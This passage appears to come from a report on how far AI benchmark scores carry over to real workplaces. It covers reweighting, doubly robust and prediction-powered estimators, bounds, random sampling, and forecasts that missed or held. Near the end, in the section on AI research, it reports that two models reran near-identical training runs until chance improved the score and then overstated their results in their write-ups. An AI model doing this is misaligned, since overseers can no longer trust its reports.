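The arithmetic is the same as in post-stratification. What Pearl and Bareinboim add is a way of drawing the assumption that justifies it. In a selection diagram, arrows run from causes to effects, and a box points to anything that may work differently in the two settings. Where there is no box, the diagram assumes no difference. For a benchmark and a workplace, the most favourable diagram is

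□ → type of task → success ← model

The mix of task types differs, but the model does equally well on each type in both places. A tester can then carry the result over by reweighting, as long as there is overlap. A less favourable diagram is

□ → completeness of the instructions → success ← model

Benchmark instructions contain everything the model needs, while instructions at work often leave things out. Reweighting could correct for this difference if the benchmark included tasks with incomplete instructions and someone had recorded how complete the instructions were in both settings. But designers usually remove such tasks, so the data needed for the adjustment are usually missing, even though the adjustment is valid under the diagram.

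In the worst case the box points directly at the outcome:

□ → success ← model

A workplace might apply a stricter standard, for example, or colleagues there might behave differently from the simulated ones, in ways nobody has measured. Reweighting the benchmark results cannot then give the right answer. In Pearl and Bareinboim's terms, the result is still "trivially" transportable if one can observe the model's success in the workplace itself, but the benchmark is then unnecessary.

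Under the general rule in *Transporting results in an observational epidemiology setting*, a result carries over unchanged if no open path leads from a box in the diagram to the outcome. It carries over after reweighting if measured variables block every such path and researchers have also measured them in the target population. For causal effects, the full criterion is necessary and sufficient, according to *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012), so when a diagram fails it, no formula can recover the effect from the same data without further assumptions.

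A box pointing at "model" wouldn't prevent us from transporting the results. Workers choose which tasks to give a model, whereas a tester gives it every item. This difference affects the success rate in a usage log, but not how well the model would do on a given task if someone assigned it.

Benchmarks also need arrows in the opposite direction. *A Causal Framework for Making Individualized Treatment Decisions in Oncology* distinguishes arrows out of a selection node, which mark real differences between populations, from arrows into one, which mark differences caused by how people collected the data. Pearl and Bareinboim's paper deals only with the former. The filters on benchmark tasks are of the latter kind:

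- type of task → included in the benchmark
- failure of earlier models → included in the benchmark

Reweighting by type can correct for the first arrow if every type has some chance of inclusion, but it can't correct for the second, because included and excluded items of the same type then differ in difficulty.

Reweighting by a stand-in for the real cause can make an estimate worse. In another of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, researchers don't know people's ages but do know their language skills, which are related to age. If the two cities have the same age distribution and New Yorkers just learn languages younger, the trial result applies unchanged, and reweighting by language skill would introduce an error. If New Yorkers are older, the unchanged result would be wrong, yet the recorded data can look the same in both cases.

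Task length is an imperfect stand-in because it depends on who does the task. METR's contractors took far longer than its maintainers to fix the same issues. If a benchmark's times came from contractors and a company's from its maintainers, the company's tasks would look shorter than the benchmark's even if the two sets were identical. Giving more weight to the benchmark's short items would then overstate how well the model would do on the company's tasks.

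A valid diagram also justifies only one step of an inference. An insurer may care about settlements reached after an adjuster reviews the model's proposal, and a separate study of reviewers helps only if they reviewed similar proposals. Reynolds gives an example from law in which one step did not support the next. Vendors advertised research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools were built to retrieve real documents, but a later evaluation found hallucinations in more than 17 percent of queries.

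### Combining predictions with weights

The weights can be calculated by hand when there are only two types of task, but real tasks differ in hundreds of ways, so researchers often train a classifier to tell benchmark tasks from target tasks. If the two training samples are the same size and the classifier gives a benchmark task an 80 percent chance of coming from the target population, that task's weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. These weights are estimates and can be wrong.

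Another option is to predict success on each target task from its features and average the predictions, but the predictions can be wrong too. A doubly robust estimator uses both:

average prediction over the target tasks + weighted average of (actual result − prediction) over the benchmark items.

In the digital work example, the right answer is 58.6 percent. Suppose the predictions are correct for checkable tasks but 10 points too high for hard-to-check ones (60 instead of 50). Their average over the target tasks is then 65.7, an error of 7.1 points. Suppose also that the estimated weights treat hard-to-check tasks as 50 percent of digital work instead of 71.4 percent. Weighting alone would give 65, an error of 6.4 points. The doubly robust estimate starts from 65.7 and subtracts half of the 10-point error measured on the hard-to-check benchmark items, which gives 60.7. The remaining error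 of 2.1 points is the error in the weight (0.214) multiplied by the error in the predictions (10 points).

Shi, Liu and Zhou (2026) derive this product in general form in *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift*. The error disappears if either the predictions or the weights are exactly right. The result still requires overlap and equal success among tasks with the same recorded features. Physical work has no items to correct the predictions, so the estimator would rely on the predictions alone.

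Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested the idea on ratings of AI conversations. The available raters and conversations differed from the target ones, and some raters dropped out. To help predict the missing human ratings, the method used ratings from language models told to answer as people with particular characteristics. The table shows how often a nominal 95 percent interval contained the true average:

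| Method | Synthetic data | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the ratings | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Weights alone | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Predictions alone | 44% | 2% | 4% |
| Doubly robust | 100% | 93% | 86% |

On PRISM, where ratings run from 1 to 100, weighting alone missed the true average by about 25 points, and the doubly robust method missed it by about half a point. The results depended heavily on how the weights were estimated. On DICES, a doubly robust version that estimated them in two separate steps produced intervals that contained the true value only 32 percent of the time.

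These are large gains, but the tests were partly artificial. Guerdan and colleagues controlled how much the samples differed, and GPT-5 produced the "human" ratings for PRISM. The method also assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics would rate the same conversation alike in both populations. The data were built to satisfy that assumption, which may not hold in real workplaces.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, found much less benefit. They used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and five set-ups of Llama models, one deliberately unhelpful. They tried to evaluate new set-ups by reweighting answers from an old one. An answer's weight is the chance that the new set-up would write it divided by the chance that the old one would.

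The raw weights were so uneven that, for most set-ups, the effective sample size was below 1 percent of the actual sample size. A stabilizing method raised it above 80 percent, but the reweighted scores still ranked only 47 percent of pairs of set-ups correctly, slightly worse than chance. The old set-up had rarely produced the kinds of answers typical of the new ones, so there was little relevant material to reweight. The calculated probabilities were also unreliable. Generating new answers and scoring them with a calibrated AI judge ranked 94.4 percent of pairs correctly, and adding the weights in a doubly robust estimator gave 94.1 percent.

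Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, explain that an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its words, so with long answers, small differences between two models multiply until most weights are close to zero and the doubly robust correction practically vanishes. Their alternative gives more weight to old answers that are similar in meaning to the new ones, and it had the lowest error in their simulations. But an answer can be similar in meaning to a correct one and still be wrong, which is a particular danger in work such as calculating a settlement.

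### Many cheap grades and a few expert ones

Grading is often the bottleneck even when the tasks themselves are a good sample. Prediction-powered inference has an AI judge grade every answer and experts grade a random subset, then uses the subset to correct the judge's average. In the version that Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, analyse, the estimate is

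judge's average on the large set − average of (judge's grade − expert's grade) on the subset.

A judge with the error rates of the automatic tests in an earlier example rejects 10 percent of acceptable work and passes 40 percent of unacceptable work. If 30 percent of a model's 2,000 answers are acceptable, the judge passes about 55 percent. Experts then grade another 100 answers chosen at random and find the judge too lenient on 28 and too strict on 3. Subtracting the difference of 25 percentage points from 55 percent gives the correct 30 percent.

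However, this estimate has a standard error of 5.1 points, compared with 4.6 for the 100 expert grades alone, because the judge is so unreliable that using it this way adds more noise than it removes. A refined version called PPI++ multiplies the judge's contribution by a number λ, which can shrink towards zero when the judge is poor. With the best λ, about 0.4 here, the standard error falls to 4.1 points, about what 125 expert grades alone would give.

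Signals that better predict success reduce the number of reliable grades needed. In *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) combined judge scores with other easily obtained information, such as the model's stated confidence, to estimate success within each subject or difficulty level. Their formula for the gain in efficiency is 1/(1 − (1 − π)R²), where π is the share of items with reliable grades and R² is the share of the variation in success that the signals explain. With π at 0.1 and R² at 0.8, the gain is about 3.6 times. On eight benchmarks, the measured gains ranged from 2.7 to 11 times. Those benchmarks have answer keys, which allowed the researchers to verify the method but make the benchmarks unlike the work that needs experts. Zhang and colleagues also derive a version for reweighting to a target mix, but don't test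 it in their experiments.

The correction fails if the experts' subset comes from a different population. Suppose a new model's work is acceptable 90 percent of the time, and the judge passes 85 percent of it. Subtracting the old model's 25-point correction gives 60 percent, which is 30 points too low. PPI++ assumes the two populations are the same, so in the tests by Guerdan and colleagues, its intervals contained the true average at most 3 percent of the time.

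Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, prefer an older correction from medical testing, the Rogan–Gladen estimator. It uses the judge's two error rates instead of its average error. Rearranging the earlier formula for automatic tests, with a again the share of acceptable work rejected and b the share of unacceptable work passed, gives

true rate = (judge's rate − b) / (1 − a − b).

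For the new model this gives (0.85 − 0.4)/0.5, or the correct 90 percent. But the standard error is larger, about 9 points for the old model with the same 100 expert grades. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference has the smaller variance in large samples, while Lee and colleagues show that their method stays unbiased when the share of good answers changes. Which method is better therefore depends on whether the two populations differ.

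The error rates can also change. If newer models produce more convincing failures, as apparently happened with the Remote Labor Index's AI judge, b rises and the Rogan–Gladen estimate is wrong too.

Landesberg and Narayan recommend checking for this by having reliable graders mark 50 to 200 answers from each new system and testing whether the calibrated judge's average error is zero. In their experiment, three set-ups passed the test, but the unhelpful one failed because the judge overrated it by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Intervals based on the judge's raw scores never contained the true value, while intervals based on the calibrated scores did about 95 percent of the time. But GPT-5 supplied the "true" grades, so the experiment is more direct evidence that a cheap model can stand in for an expensive one than that either can stand in for people.

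*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) proves that reliable inference needs continued human sampling as long as the judge is imperfect, so evaluators still need experts after calibrating a judge. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) shows how to calculate the number of human grades needed for a given precision, and treats expert ratings as the standard in areas such as mental health.

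Most of this work addresses missing grades, where the model has attempted the tasks and an expert could mark any of its answers for a fee. Task types that never entered the benchmark are a different problem, because the model has produced no answers for an expert or a judge to mark.

### Bounds for missing types

When a benchmark omits a type of task, its results can still limit the range of possible overall success rates. The economist Charles Manski developed bounds for missing data that assume nothing about the missing values except their possible range. In the invented benchmark, the two digital types contribute 0.2 × 80 + 0.5 × 50 = 41 percentage points to the success rate for all work. Physical tasks contribute 0.3 × q, where q is their unknown success rate. Since q is between 0 and 100 percent, the overall rate is between 41 and 71 percent.

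The bounds are 30 points wide because the missing share is 30 percent, so adding digital items can't narrow them. They are also calculated as if the two digital success rates were known exactly. Allowing for sampling error in those rates, mostly from the ten hard-to-check items, widens the range to roughly 25 to 87 percent.

Wide bounds can still be informative. If the digital rates are right, the model's success rate across all work must be lower than its raw score of 77 percent, even if it never fails at a physical task. Comparisons between models are less certain. A second model that scores 10 points higher on both digital types gains 7 points overall from digital work, but physical work could add or subtract up to 30 points from that lead.

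Extra assumptions narrow the bounds. If the model does no better on physical tasks than on hard-to-check digital ones, q is at most 50 percent and the upper bound falls to 56. The earlier robot results make that assumption plausible for most models, although success rates varied a lot with the choice of tasks. If q is at most 20 percent, the range is 41 to 47.

Sensitivity analysis finds how wrong an assumption would have to be to change a decision. If a company would adopt the model only if it succeeded at at least half of the company's work, then 41 + 0.3q must be at least 50, so q must be at least 30 percent. Someone who knows the company's physical work can then judge whether that is realistic.

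The same method applies to the assumption that success rates are equal within a type. If the model does d points worse on unsampled hard-to-check tasks than on the ten in the benchmark, the estimate for digital work is 58.6 − 0.714d, which falls below 50 percent once d exceeds 12 points. The best of the five models showed a gap of about that size between the public GDPval tasks and the new ones, so a buyer could not safely rule it out. *Data integration in causal inference* recommends that researchers routinely check how sensitive their results are to such assumptions.

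Unlabelled examples of the target tasks can't replace the assumptions. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove a version of this in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* for AI judges that give a probability that an answer is correct. Two target populations can look identical until someone marks the answers, yet any method of correcting the judge's probabilities will be off by at least 25 points on average in one of them.

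### Testing a random sample

The direct remedy is to draw tasks at random from the target population, have the model do them, and have experts mark the results. For a margin of error of m at 95 percent confidence, the number of tasks is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m².

The required number of tasks is largest when the success rate p is 50 percent. With m = 0.05, the formula then gives 384.2, so 385 tasks are enough at any success rate. About 77 would be checkable, 192 hard to check and 116 physical. A margin of 10 points takes only 97 tasks, and even that sample would give a narrower range than the assumption-free bounds.

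Random selection satisfies both assumptions because every type of task has a chance of inclusion and nobody picks tasks for being convenient or difficult. The required sample size hardly depends on the size of the population, so 385 tasks would be enough for a company with 10,000 tasks or 10 million. At half an hour of expert time per answer, marking them would take about 193 hours, not counting setup for the physical trials.

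Existing benchmark results can reduce the number of new tasks the company needs to test. If the 90 checkable items are a fair sample of checkable work, it needs to test only hard-to-check and physical tasks. About 172 hard-to-check and 104 physical tasks would give a 5-point margin, for a total of 276 new tasks instead of 385. Prediction-powered inference could also reduce the amount of expert grading, with experts grading a subset drawn from the company's own tasks.

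The formula assumes independent tasks, but *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) notes that tasks from the same source can share features that make their results correlated. Suppose a researcher takes about 32 tasks from each of 12 companies, and results within a company have a correlation of just 0.05. The sample of 385 then gives about as much precision as 150 independent tasks. Spreading the same number of tasks across many more companies would give a much more precise estimate.

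The hardest part is usually making a list of tasks to draw from. An insurer already has a register of claims, and it could pick claims at random as they arrive, before anyone can trim them. The model could read the incoming file and propose a settlement while an adjuster handles the claim as usual. This would test the model's judgement about the burst pipe without risk to the homeowner, but not its ability to bargain with the builder, because the builder would be answering the adjuster. To measure that, the insurer would have to let the model negotiate some randomly chosen disputes under supervision. If it tests everything except bargaining, that type of task is still missing, and the result needs bounds again.

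A random sample of tasks also becomes outdated as the company's work changes, and each new model has to be tested again. Reusing the same tasks saves money only as long as developers can't train on them, so the company would have to keep them private.

A very small sample from the target population can be more useful than a sophisticated correction of results from a different one. Afrin and Shihab compared ways of adjusting AI judges' confidence across eight subject areas, using 13 judges and 1,176 transfers from one area to another. Adjustments fitted to just 16 marked answers from the new area did harm in 9 percent of cases, while those fitted in the old area did harm in 34 percent. The tests used only 40 questions per area and mostly small models, and they concerned confidence rather than success rates. A success rate near 50 percent measured on 16 tasks would have a margin of error of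 about 25 percentage points, which is too wide for most decisions but narrow enough to cast serious doubt on a claimed rate of 90 percent.

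## Forecasts from benchmark scores that missed, and some that held

Forecasters have seldom had a random sample of the tasks they made predictions about. They started from published benchmark scores, and some of their forecasts can now be checked. A forecast may have missed because the benchmark tasks were unrepresentative, but also because test questions leaked into the training data, or because customers, regulators or insurers limited the use of a system that could do the work.

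### "Superhuman" reading in 2018

In January 2018 a model from the Chinese company Alibaba scored 82.44 on SQuAD, a reading test with over 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles, compared with 82.304 for people. Alizila's *Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension* quotes Luo Si, Alibaba's chief scientist for language processing, on "the milestone where machines surpass humans in reading comprehension". Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018) reports Luo's forecast that the technology could gradually take on customer service, museum tutorials and patients' medical questions, "decreasing the need for human input in an unprecedented way".

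The model's lead over people was only 0.136 points, which could easily be chance, since each score would have a standard error of about 0.12 points even on 100,000 questions. The choice of task mattered more. The model had to find the phrase in a given passage that answered a question, but a customer asking a shop about a broken kettle doesn't supply a passage containing the solution.

Melanie Mitchell (2024), in *"AI now beats humans at basic tasks": Really?*, warns against confusing a benchmark named after an ability with the ability itself. She also lists reasons scores can mislead that are unrelated to the choice of tasks, such as leaked questions and shortcuts. One system recognized malignant skin tumours partly by the rulers in the photographs, which were less common in pictures of harmless tumours. SQuAD's narrow task is enough to explain why the claim about reading went too far.

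Luo's forecast about applications is harder to judge. Alibaba already used related technology to answer shoppers' questions, and many people now ask chatbots about their health. But those chatbots use much more general models than the one tested, and Luo gave no date.

### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the job better within five years, or ten at most. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, recalls that nobody on stage objected and that the argument seemed compelling because deep learning had recently succeeded on images. Benchmark results soon appeared to confirm Hinton's forecast. In 2017, CheXNet detected pneumonia in chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists.

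The ten years have now passed, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that the number of active radiologists in the US has grown by about 10 percent and that their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. Hinton has since said that he was speaking only about image analysis. He has also said that he spoke too broadly, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*.

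Task selection explains part of the miss. Mousa writes in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that developers assemble medical datasets from scans with an unambiguous diagnosis and leave out dark, blurred or oddly angled ones. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60 percent of the models but only a minority of US imaging. Of the models in 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38 percent had been tested at a single hospital, and accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points elsewhere.

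RSNA (2023), the North American radiology society, described a study that used 2,040 consecutive chest X-rays from four Danish hospitals rather than hand-picked images. In it, 72 radiologists outperformed four commercial AI tools, though newer models may do better.

Other causes would have remained even if the tools had read every scan perfectly. Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading, and some malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone. Cheaper and faster imaging also increased demand, and radiologists' caseloads rose by 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025.

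Reading scans is also only part of a radiologist's job. In a 2012 study of three hospitals, it took up 36 percent of staff radiologists' time. If that figure held everywhere, automating all image reading would have removed about a third of the work. Radiologists who work remotely probably spend a larger share of their time on images.

Gans separates Hinton's prediction about image reading from his advice to stop training radiologists, which depended on much that Hinton didn't know about the profession. Gans and his co-authors examined the same case in their book *Prediction Machines* and concluded that people would keep five roles in the short and medium term, including choosing which image to take and overriding the machine when they had information it lacked. That forecast, which they based on what radiologists do rather than on a score, has held.

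An older technology, software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms, had already failed to repeat its good trial results in clinics. It improved doctors' accuracy in trials in the 1990s, and by 2010 doctors used it for about 74 percent of US mammograms. A study of 430,000 mammograms found that clinics using it performed 20 percent more biopsies but detected no more cancer. In an experiment Mousa describes, specialists working with the software caught barely half of the cancers, while others reading the same films without it caught 68 percent. Many of those using it apparently took the absence of a mark as a sign that the film was clean, an error that testing the software alone could not have revealed.

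### Medical exams and people with symptoms

Language models' near-perfect scores on medical licensing exams encouraged a widely shared hope, more than one person's dated forecast, that chatbots could become a "new front door" to healthcare. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this idea in an Oxford-led randomized trial, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026).

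Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as one about a student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. The 1,298 participants, all adults in the UK, had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers assigned 340 people to GPT-4o, 343 to Llama 3 and 314 to Command R+. The other 301 were a control group and could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Most people did two scenarios, for a total of 600 responses in each group.

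The models did much better when they received the whole scenario directly:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chooses the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used a chatbot identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases. The control group's odds of identifying one were 1.76 times as high. All four groups chose the right course of action about 43 percent of the time.

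The table shows where information was lost. On average, the models' success in naming a condition fell from 95 to 69 percent when they had to rely on what participants told them. The rate fell by at least another 34 points between the chatbot's reply and the participant's answer. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out information needed for a correct answer. The models also responded inconsistently. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

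This miss comes mostly from task selection. An exam question contains everything needed to answer it, and someone with medical training has decided what to include. Bean, Payne and colleagues also scored the models on 236 exam questions about the same conditions. Exam scores above 80 percent sometimes went with participant success rates below 20 percent, and the two were largely uncorrelated. When simulated patients replaced the participants, they named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, but their results in each scenario had no relation to real people's.

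The participants were acting out an illness, so they may have tried less hard than people with real symptoms. The trial also took place in autumn 2024, with models that are now old. A newer model might ask better questions, but a higher exam score would not be evidence that it does.

### Developers who were slower with AI

In early 2025 the leading models had time horizons of about an hour on METR's software tasks. METR later acknowledged that many readers thought this applied to all tasks. It was also natural to infer that such models would save programmers time.

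Between February and June 2025, METR tested whether AI speeds up experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. They expected AI to speed them up, and afterwards they still believed it had, but tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent.

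The trial doesn't contradict the time horizons, because it measured how long people took to do the work, not whether a model could finish a job alone. Instructing a model and correcting its work can take longer than doing the job without it, especially for someone who knows the code well. Task selection probably also contributed to the result, because the tasks came from large projects whose standards went beyond passing automatic tests.

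METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones, and more than 800 tasks. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI shortened tasks by 18 percent for the returning developers (interval from 38 percent shorter to 9 percent longer) and by 4 percent for the new ones (15 percent shorter to 9 percent longer). METR considers these figures unreliable because the developers had become selective about taking part.

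Some people refused to join the study because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did join, 30 to 50 percent said they had withheld tasks for the same reason. One said he left out tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him twenty. Pay had also fallen from $150 an hour to $50, which made working without AI even less attractive.

Suppose AI saves 5 percent of the time on four fifths of a developer's tasks and 90 percent on the rest, for an average saving of 22 percent. If the developer submits only the first group, even a perfectly randomized trial will measure 5 percent. Randomization makes the comparison fair for the tasks in the trial but doesn't affect which tasks are submitted. Unlike chatbot users, who bring the tasks that suit the model, the developers in METR's trial kept those tasks back, so METR thinks its estimate is probably too low.

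A later pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), removed the choice of task by giving every participant eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster. It randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI, which removes one reason to refuse to take part. But the pilot compared two models on one task whose result a computer can time, so it can't show how much either model helps with the work developers choose for themselves.

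### From coding scores to research

By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had reached 93.9 percent on SWE-bench. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) called the benchmark a reliable proxy for coding competence and concluded that AI could now automate a major part of AI research and development. Two experiments later that year showed which part AI could automate.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished papers. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to rented processors. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers by conference standards on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

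The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical fault without help, so Clark's conclusion holds for that part of the work. They were bad at deciding what to try and when to start over. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. When AI reviewers criticized the design, the agents added caveats instead of changing it.

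Task selection is a good explanation, because coding benchmarks supply the problem and a test for the answer. The graders could also have affected the results, since they knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own views on how to answer the questions. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw almost all the same failures, which makes a fault in the original set-up less likely.

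Before the results were known, twelve of the paper's co-authors estimated the chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Their median estimate was 30 percent. If each paper independently had that chance, both would fail 49 percent of the time, so the two rejections are only weak evidence against the estimate. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about the engineering expected the agent to get stuck in errors it couldn't resolve, and they were clearly wrong.

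*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test that required a new idea but had a measurable result. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a training method. Epoch AI compared their methods with one that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. At equal training time, Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and both overstated the results in their write-ups.

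The models could measure their own progress, so a lack of automatic grading doesn't fully explain this failure. They do better at refining something that already exists. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, and Kirgis and colleagues list this work among the experiments where agents beat the human baseline. Inventing a new method seems to be a separate difficulty. Even GPT-6 Astra, which had probably learned the human method in training, did not fully match it.

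Models with leading scores also fall short in work other than research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. The best two earned 65 percent of the available credit in October. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that neither of these newer models met the standard for employees, although they led Epoch AI's overall index of benchmark scores. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, had earlier found that AI failed at all his tasks. His forecast that this would change by the end of the decade is still open.

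### Mathematics went further than doubters expected

Forecasts about mathematics instead underestimated progress. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction, gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as 2025. AI experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

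One could still reasonably argue that this would mean little for research. Olympiad problems are short, and contestants know that each has a solution a gifted teenager can find in a few hours. Specialists may have tried for decades to solve an open problem without success.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate in *On mass-produced math* that the model had attempted about 4,000. It solved 63 percent of the 372 completely and special cases of another 27 percent. Only 21 percent of the results were counterexamples, so the model did more than search for exceptions to conjectures. The Riemann hypothesis was proved on 20 November. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) credits the proof to Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models.

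*100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) quotes the mathematician Tim Santens, who wrote that he had thought one of OpenAI's results was "complete science fiction". Such recollections show how surprised people were, but they are weaker evidence than forecasts written down beforehand.

The doubters had noticed a real difference between contests and research, but it mattered less than whether a result can be checked. Research mathematics is longer and harder than an olympiad, yet a proof is still either valid or not, and a computer can check it if someone writes it in a formal language. Complete formal proofs were available for 42 percent of OpenAI's results. Wei's verifier's rule would have suggested that models could be trained to do research mathematics, but less readily to judge which experiments are worth running.

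This doesn't show that the olympiad score was a good predictor, because developers trained their models for another year between the two results, possibly on research problems. The model completely solved about 234 of 4,000 problems, or about 6 percent. That rate is very high for open problems, but someone who saw only the successes would greatly overestimate the model's chance of solving any particular one.

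### Famous misses are a selected sample

People remember Hinton's forecast because it missed so badly. Journalists have little reason to write, ten years later, about a correct forecast that a model would get slightly better at a routine task. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 forecasts miss, and that journalists retell half of the misses but only 1 percent of the successes. Readers then hear about 50 misses and nine successes, so about 85 percent of the forecasts they know of were wrong, compared with 10 percent of all forecasts.

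The cases above therefore show that forecasts from benchmark scores can fail, and some of the ways they fail, but not how often. Estimating the failure rate requires a list of forecasts compiled before the outcomes were known. Two such lists exist for AI, but they mostly contain forecasts of benchmark scores, not forecasts based on those scores.

The 2022 tournament had 169 participants. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have been settled. Participants underestimated progress on the olympiad and on three benchmarks, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. On average, superforecasters had given these four outcomes a probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent. But participants were too optimistic about some other technologies, expecting cheaper green hydrogen and more carbon capture than followed. On the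 full set of questions, individuals did no better than a simple program that continued the existing trend.

Forecasts made a year ahead did better. Around the end of 2024, 421 people, many of them early in careers in AI, predicted where several measures would stand a year later. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

| | At the time | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
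| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems; expert baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

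On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecast was off by 10 points on average. A forecast of no change would have been off by about 30 points, even starting from the higher scores that OpenAI's o3 had set on two of the benchmarks around that time. The median forecasts for these four benchmarks held fairly well, and so did the one for RE-Bench.

The last two rows are closer to the inferences this report examines because they concern effects outside the tests. Revenue was nearly twice its forecast, while public concern was less than a third of its forecast. The revenue forecast started from a figure that was a few months out of date, but Epoch AI estimates that a correct figure would have raised the forecast only to about $19 billion. Because one forecast was too low and the other too high, no single correction to benchmark scores would have fixed both.

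The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of its models' risks. Respondents thought it more likely than not that the ratings for cybersecurity and autonomy would rise, and both did. Those two risks depend heavily on coding and computer use, which the benchmarks in the survey cover. Respondents put the chance of a higher rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks at 30 percent, and that rating rose too. Three outcomes are too few to establish a pattern, but they are consistent with the idea that scores better predict outcomes that depend on the skills tested.

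Accuracy in forecasting scores may be little help in judging larger claims. In the survey, people who expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected this later. In the tournament, accuracy on the settled questions was almost uncorrelated with people's estimates of long-term risks.

Even these lists are selected, because an organizer needs questions whose outcome somebody can look up on a fixed date. That favours benchmark scores and revenue over whether a model can settle a dispute with a builder. The tournament's resolved questions are also the short-term ones, and the next group will not be resolved until 2030.
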